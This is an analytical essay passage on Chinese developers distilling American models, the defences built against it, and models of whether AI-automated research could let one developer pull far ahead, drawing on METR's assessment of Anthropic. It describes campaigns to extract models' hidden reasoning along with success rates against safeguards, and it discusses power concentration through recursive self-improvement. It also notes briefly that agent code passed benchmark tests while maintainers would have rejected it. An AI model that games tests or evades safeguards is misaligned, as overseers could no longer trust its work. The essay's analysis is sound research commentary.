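Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves very few for DeepSeek. It said MiniMax focused on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

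Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that he thinks DeepSeek's use of Claude will have a negligible effect on its next model. He thinks a small team was probably responsible for that use and that few others at the company knew about it. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, by contrast, may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what is enough to distil R1, and Lambert thinks that much data could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training.

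The next accusation was against Alibaba. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September it had raised the figure to 151 million, mostly software engineering and long tasks, ChinaTalk reports. Anthropic's September report counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, so Alibaba probably accounted for most of them.

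The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation that month, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies described distillation as "the core" of these companies' strategy. They gave only rough amounts, billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which are too vague to support so strong a claim.

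OpenAI also accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models in July 2026. It logged 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, mostly on 24 and 25 July, but did not disclose how many requests worked or how many users had links to Moonshot (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the requests on those two days can hardly explain that model's scores. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation.

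Other critics object more to the accusation than to the facts. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise objects to treating a widely accepted technique as theft. Anthropic's position is also awkward because music publishers are suing it for more than $3 billion for training Claude on their song lyrics, which Anthropic defends as fair use. These arguments matter for law and fairness, but they do not show that distillation contributed little.

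*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 in which researchers explain how they trained on leading models. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though they could have picked that up from the many chatbot answers now on the web. It is therefore fairly clear that Chinese developers distil American models. How much they do so is less certain, because the figures come from companies that would gain from restrictions on these competitors.

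### How many months copying is worth

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the lead that American developers' greater compute should give them. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank first put the leading American developers' compute at 16 times that of their Chinese counterparts, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. It then used the past relation between compute and capability to calculate that this advantage should be worth about 13 months. Finally, it used DeepSeek's R1 experiments and a little other evidence to estimate that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months.

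Sixteenfold is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. Epoch's "several-fold" saving falls in the same range, since by this arithmetic a threefold saving is worth five months and a sixfold one a little over eight. Epoch also relied on the R1 experiments, however, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months and reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks it could almost double without distillation.

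One of the estimate's several weak points is the ratio of 16, which may be far too high for the chips that train frontier models. If the ratio were five, the lag predicted from compute alone would be about seven months. Epoch measured the same lag, so there would be no difference to attribute to distillation.

The R1 experiments are also an imperfect guide. DeepSeek distilled its own model and could use all of its reasoning, while a competitor often gets only answers and summaries. DeepSeek also tested the students largely on mathematics and science questions, where distillation does well. But its students were much smaller than a flagship such as Kimi K3, and a larger student should be able to keep more of what it learns.

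It is also uncertain how many months of lead a given compute advantage provides. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, the same fourfold saving would equal a lead of 7 to 14 months.

Finally, subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves almost exactly the observed lag, which is suspicious because hired staff, published papers and cheap second-hand data would then seem to have contributed nothing. If they did contribute, either the 6.5-month or the 13-month figure must be wrong.

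Some people accept that distillation happens but give more weight to what Chinese developers invented. 80,000 Hours calls DeepSeek's way of getting more out of fewer chips revolutionary. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also learned to reason from rule-based rewards, without examples from a teacher model. Just Security, a website on national security law, says Chinese efficiency clearly did not come from engineering alone, but the published numbers for DeepSeek are small.

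AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* takes a middle position, arguing that Chinese researchers have made important discoveries of their own, especially in efficiency, but mostly in order to build products that resemble American ones. Its main example is ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as arguing that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake. The Information, an American news site, attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The ban makes ByteDance a useful test. If its models stay as close to the frontier as those of companies that distil, distillation helps less than the Institute for Progress thinks.

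### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning, which is the most useful training material. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic claimed that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, limited how reasoning could move between accounts and added automatic filters. It says the filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. It also began charging for some blocked requests. Hindustan Times puts the possible cost to Anthropic at 5% to 7% of its revenue.

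If a company had been collecting 100 billion tokens, a 90% reduction would leave 10 billion and a 99% reduction would leave 1 billion. R1's students needed about 4 billion, so only the larger reduction would leave less than they needed. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, a French report, points out that the result comes from Anthropic's own evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the measures will keep working. The figure also covers only reasoning, and presumably only the campaigns Anthropic detected.

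OpenAI tested its defences by attacking its own models with automated tools that adapted to each response. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish summary, reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra's first set of safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Applied to July's 16,000 requests, a 54% success rate would recover more than 8,000 transcripts, and a 0.2% rate about 32. These results come from a company testing its own product.

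Another OpenAI experiment raises doubts about how much hiding a model's reasoning helps. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other learned only from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see. After the first round of training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels. OpenAI still took the results as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills.

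If the same holds for other skills, cutting the flow of reasoning by 99% would remove far less than 99% of the benefit of distillation. ChinaTalk makes a similar point about coding agents, which have to show customers the code they write and the actions they take. A competitor can check that code with tests, train on it and then continue with its own reinforcement learning. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, where ChinaTalk thinks they have copied the most.

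There are some early signs that the new restrictions are having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with them, and Reuters' sources partly blamed them for the expected delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. But tighter rules on rented chips arrived at almost the same time, so if the gap were longer in 2027, we couldn't tell from that alone which change caused it. The defences also can't undo what Chinese models have already learned. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil lets them "lock in gains", which they can build on.

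By the Institute for Progress's estimate, ending distillation completely would leave Chinese developers about 13 months behind, near the bottom of the range in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028. Unless Chinese developers also lost compute, defences against distillation would have to work almost perfectly to produce even that gap.

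## Why automated AI research could widen a small lead

So far, people have done most AI research, and rivals have stayed within months of the leader through published papers, staff moves, shared suppliers and copied outputs. *Automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, could change this. The first developer to achieve it might improve its systems faster than rivals could learn from them. Amadori and colleagues describe a view that any gap between the leader and its rivals "could only grow over time" from then on. That would be true only if each improvement made the next one come sooner, or if rivals never got the same speed-up.

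### How better AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). The lead author, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, is not the Chan who testified to Congress about Chinese AI. His co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have a stake in the subject.

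Some researchers describe a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it again. They focus on software, meaning algorithms, data and code, because a developer can use better software almost immediately, whereas factories need time to produce better chips.

An automated research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so those chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

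A large workforce does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the research effort. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress increases with effort, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

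The *returns to research effort*, *r*, are the ratio *λ*/*β*:

- If *r* is below 1, ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays the same.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.

Progress can still speed up sharply when *r* is below 1. Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers could bring a burst of progress, which would then die down.

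### From an estimate of r to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The difference between the two exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling takes 76% as long.
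2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, times.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for the efficiency of training.
4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

Seventeen months after AI systems have fully automated the research, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains so far fall short of the point where progress would speed itself up.

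The result depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. A doubling every 4.5 months means more than a sixfold gain each year. The usual estimate is three- to fourfold, which gives 23 to 29 months in the same calculation. But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

The value of *r* is even more uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which is a rough proxy. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to software may have come from the extra computing power.

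Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* supports this last doubt. It suggests that most software progress may have come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. If so, a company that added millions of AI researchers but no chips would gain less from them than the historical record implies.

Other omissions could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable system as equal to a larger number of ordinary researchers, though many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Eventually *r* must fall below 1, because software cannot improve beyond physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

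In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a separate estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the software loop alone would keep accelerating at about 50%. Tom Davidson also co-wrote Chan's paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction, and *r* captures only the first, diminishing returns. Another is a shortage of computing power and data. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not sustain an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they would have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers already use very small experiments to predict some large-scale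 results.

Data may be less of an obstacle in AI research than in other fields. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, but AI systems can also learn by attempting tasks and seeing whether they succeed. In AI research they can test a change and see the result quickly, while progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory experiments.

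Tasks that AI systems cannot do would also hold up the rest of the research. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 15 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed distinguished between carrying out experiments and choosing good ideas, and many expected the second to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was mainly in telling good ideas from bad ones. Chan and colleagues argue that hard tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation spreads fast enough, but accept that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

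The last friction is training time, since a large run can take three months or more however many AI researchers are available. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between an improvement in capability and the moment it makes research more productive. A leader four months ahead could finish only one such run before its follower reached the same starting point. It could improve an existing model in the meantime, which is much faster than training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go. Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's fast takeoff very unlikely now, partly because of training time.

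### Two developers four months apart

Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another, which is the average lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026. The leader then automates its research, and its progress immediately becomes ten times as fast. Four months later, it has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace, while the follower has only just reached the point where the leader automated its research. The lead has grown from four months' worth of progress to 40, and the follower would need more than three years at the old pace to cover that distance.

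If the follower automates its research in month 4 and also becomes ten times as fast, it makes the leader's 40 months' worth of progress in the next four months. By then the leader has made another 40 months' worth. The follower still reaches every level of capability four months after the leader, but the gap in progress between them is ten times as large.

The next stage depends on *r*. The table shows the leader's advantage in months of progress at the old pace. The rates of fading and acceleration are invented and change once every four months.

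| Case | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up, and its pace stays the same | 4 | 40 | 76 | 112 | 148 | 184 |
| Both speed up, and the pace stays the same (*r* = 1) | 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both speed up, and the pace then halves every four months (*r* below 1) | 4 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both speed up, and the pace then doubles every four months (*r* above 1) | 4 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |

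The first row assumes that the follower never automates its research, which contributes most to a runaway lead. The other three assume that the follower has the same methods and enough chips to use them. With *r* below 1, the follower is still four months behind, but the gap in capability shrinks because four months brings little progress by then. With *r* above 1, the gap grows until progress approaches its limits. Amadori and colleagues' phrase "could only grow" therefore fits the first and last rows but not the middle two.

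All four rows also assume that overall progress becomes ten times as fast. In *AI 2027*, algorithms supply half of AI progress. If only that half speeds up tenfold, overall progress becomes 5.5 times as fast, and the four-month lead grows to 22 months' worth of progress instead of 40.

A gradual speed-up also widens the gap less at first. On Chan and colleagues' path, the leader takes 17 months to reach ten times today's pace. A follower four months behind on the same path would then have software about one-eighteenth as good, a gap of roughly 19 months' progress at today's pace (calculated from their equation). The gap is smaller than four full months at the tenfold pace would produce, because the leader was moving only about three times as fast as today four months earlier.

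*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country with a capability index that runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of the index in the last three. A follower four months behind on the same path would be 0.04 below the leader at the start. When the leader reached 1, the follower would be at about 0.41 (calculated from Gan's equation). The scenario is illustrative, but it shows how the same four-month lag could matter far more at the end than at the start.

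### Reasons the leader might speed up more

The equal follower in these examples has as much computing power as the leader. Real followers often have less, and when research is automated, a company's chips also determine how many researchers it has. Davidson and colleagues expect whoever owns the most AI chips and starts with the best algorithms to go through a software explosion faster and reach more advanced capabilities first. In Gan's model, four times as much research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, so a sixteenfold advantage quadruples it. When people do the research, a company can partly make up for a shortage of chips by hiring talented staff, but hiring would help less if AI systems did the work.

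The leader could also keep its best systems to itself. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including academics and researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In a stricter count of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such systems internal and a fifth expected companies to release them.

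Twelve interviewees gave the most common reason for keeping such a system private, which was that selling it would help competitors speed up too. Ten said that chips serving customers cannot do research at the same time, and one of them suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries. Six warned that others might copy or misuse a released system. A company that kept its best system private would also stop rivals from training their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation.

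Kokotajlo's original argument depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own unshared work, so secrecy would make the argument more plausible. The unshared portion would be much larger if AI systems inside one company made most of the discoveries and no departing employee understood them all. Six interviewees worried that whoever automated research first would concentrate power, and one expected a "winner-take-all" contest for permanent control.

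This reasoning also supports calls for countries to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Advocates of racing expect AGI, and a decisive strategic advantage, to follow soon after AI can substantially speed up its own development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate the others.

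A lead can also widen without AI systems doing research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies. In some simulations, the leader uses its AI more widely, learns from that use and invests the profits in more hardware, until a modest lead becomes an extreme one. In others, the gap closes because technology spreads or investment is slow. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance.

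His model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can reliably control it, so it describes possibilities rather than forecasting them. It also shows a downside of secrecy, since a company that keeps its best system internal loses the revenue and experience that come from selling it, which drive the economic version of the loop.

### Reasons the follower might keep up

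Many interviewees thought companies would have to sell their systems. Ten cited companies' dependence on investors and revenue, and one start-up founder said that companies needed to raise another $20 billion every year, which required growing sales. An interviewee at a frontier company saw "vast incentives for them to trade with the rest of the world", because AI companies know little about other industries. If the leader sold its automated researcher, any rival could rent it, unless the leader sold only a weaker version. Seven interviewees expected governments to intervene if a company tried to keep such a system to itself.

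Only three of the 25 thought no company could keep its advantage for long, citing staff who change jobs, spying and parallel discovery. But the history of reasoning models and AlphaFold supports them. Theft would have an even larger effect under automated research, as Aschenbrenner warned, because the thief would get the leader's automated researcher. The thief would still need chips to run it, and might have only enough for far fewer copies.

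Gan's model includes this kind of leakage. The follower advances through its own research and also closes about 11% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. At the start, this learning provides 81% of the follower's progress. In the model, the help grows as the gap widens, whereas Bostrom's cycling comparison implies that it shrinks. Leakage would limit how far ahead the leader can get if Gan is right, but would stop helping a follower that had fallen far behind if Bostrom is right.

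A follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. In Gan's model, if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to make up a six-month lag. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, less than the lag itself, because it would have more chips than the leader had at the same stage. Gan did not measure any of these rates. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and he chose the rate of leakage to match them.

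The frictions also tend to help the follower. If ideas become harder to find, the leader must spend more effort on each new step while the follower repeats known ones. If experiments need chips, the leader's extra AI researchers will have to wait for them. Eleven of the people Field and colleagues interviewed named computing power as a possible limit on automated research, and five named data. But a chip shortage also slows a poorer follower, and it could widen the gap if the leader has many more chips.

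A follower might also start late because it does not expect the loop to work. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese companies are "very application oriented" and that people there think an intelligence explosion is years away. Academics in the study were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies, who regularly discuss the possibility at work. The company researchers know more about current systems, but their employers also benefit when investors believe in rapid progress.

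The interviews show which arguments researchers find convincing, but not how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and found some of the 25 they interviewed through papers on self-improving AI. They used Claude to sort the answers for their charts. The interviews also predate a year of rapid progress in automated coding.

### If software alone is not enough

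The software loop is the most likely to help a single company. Davidson and colleagues also describe a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which robots build more factories. They expect AI to automate software first and production last. They give figures, which they call very rough, for an explosion driven by software alone, by software and chip design together, and by all three loops.

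| What drives the explosion | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute | Longest delay in the loop | Who would share control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 10¹² times | Training a new model (months) | Owners of AI chips and algorithms, mostly American |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% | 10¹⁸ times | Making new chips (many months) | Also chip-industry companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
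| Software, chip technology and chip production | about 90% | 10²³ times | Building factories (years) | Also much of heavy industry, including in China and the Gulf states |

The percentages don't account for regulation and conflict, which could stop any of the loops. The route most likely to keep accelerating is also the slowest and involves the most countries, so it is the least likely to leave one company in control. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, but only if it is large enough for the leader to "pull very far ahead".

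They also find it plausible that software would rapidly improve about a thousandfold and then slow down, with further progress depending on better chips and new factories. A thousandfold gain in effective compute is about the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The leader would be that far ahead for a while, but its followers would have time to catch up while it waited for hardware, as in the third row of the four-month example.

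How long the leader could keep going before it had to wait depends on how much further software can improve. The estimate of 10¹² assumes that the first human-level AI will need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, and that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the human brain. Davidson and colleagues relied on interviews with experts for such guesses. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a summary of the work behind the estimate of 1.2, one of its authors agreed that the uncertainty about this limit was far wider than their simulations had allowed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

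## Evidence from 2026 on whether AI-driven research is separating developers

Calculations of how a small lead might grow assume that a company has fully automated its research. No company had done so by late 2026, but AI systems were doing enough of the work for outsiders to look for an effect. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that most of the speed-up came from AI. METR studied only one company, so its findings do not show whether Anthropic was pulling ahead or its rivals had sped up as well.

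### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

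The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

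The ratio depends partly on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

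In Anthropic's own analysis, its best scores rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which is roughly five months of progress. A later model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the trend.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview and called its gains "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance" (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). The two claims are compatible if AI's contribution grew during 2026. But Mythos Preview is part of why the line since October 2025 is so steep, so the scores alone cannot show that AI caused the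 acceleration. METR had other reasons for thinking it did, and Anthropic removed them from the public version.

### Redactions and METR's own doubts

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and members of METR's team disagreed with one another.

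Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that the company would provide an analysis in the coming weeks.

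METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate could be too high because AECI favours tasks whose answers a computer or a model can check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

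The reliance on checkable tasks is a serious limitation, because choosing what to research is not such a task. The problem appears even in ordinary programming. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report as inadequate. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

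In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's assessment, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

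Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Because the threshold is relative to Anthropic's own past progress, its rivals could all meet the same standard at the same time.

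### What a doubled pace requires of researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled a company's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two:

1. Better algorithms are only one of the two sources of effective compute. If the growth of the other, training compute, has not sped up, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
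2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of the work done. Researchers must therefore do four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes ever more work. Cotra's rough figure for the present is a factor of ten.

Anthropic's staff reported something similar. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. This only mildly supports Cotra's estimate, because people judge their own productivity poorly, which is partly why METR had faulted Anthropic's earlier survey. Counts of code are also unreliable. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much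 code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that the increase still implied coding agents had more than doubled what researchers could do.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's overall progress doubles in January 2027, when AI makes its algorithmic research three times as fast. If METR's central estimate is right and AI caused all of the speed-up, Anthropic reached that point about three months earlier. If AI caused only 80% of it, the equivalent multiplier for algorithmic research is 2.6 instead of 3. But OpenBrain starts with a lead of 3 to 9 months over its competitors, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind were close to Anthropic at the start of this period.

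### Claude's share of the research and OpenAI's research intern

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so their mistakes or biases could affect the result. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. A few months of data are a weak basis for that projection, since the easiest work is usually handed over first.

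Staff interviewed by METR said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and that its fully autonomous contributions still mattered less, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". Its post "Research acceleration" defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

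Anthropic's index and OpenAI's milestone cannot show which company is ahead, because Anthropic estimates what share of its work Claude leads, while OpenAI describes the kind of task its system can complete. But both companies reported substantial automation within two weeks of each other, which makes it less likely that Anthropic alone has sped up.

Neither claim shows whether the gains will keep compounding. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on this question in a METR note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. METR's assessment of Anthropic is consistent with either answer, because a large addition of AI labour can double the pace for a while even if *r* is below 1. METR found no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms,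 data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in its current view.

### Whether Anthropic is leaving others behind

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Bot Mutiny and Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making its recent gains look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case the others' scores would be a poor guide to their real progress and 1.4 could be too low. The 1.4 figure pools all the developers' models, so it does not measure Anthropic's rivals alone.

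Suppose Anthropic and a rival were level and progressing at the same pace in October 2025, and Anthropic then sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the rival kept its old pace, after a year it would be almost 11 months of old-pace progress behind. If it sped up by a factor of 1.4, it would be six months of that progress behind, which it could cover in a little over four months at its new pace. If it sped up as much as Anthropic, it would not be behind. METR's evidence does not favour any of these cases, since nobody has published comparable internal data from a rival.

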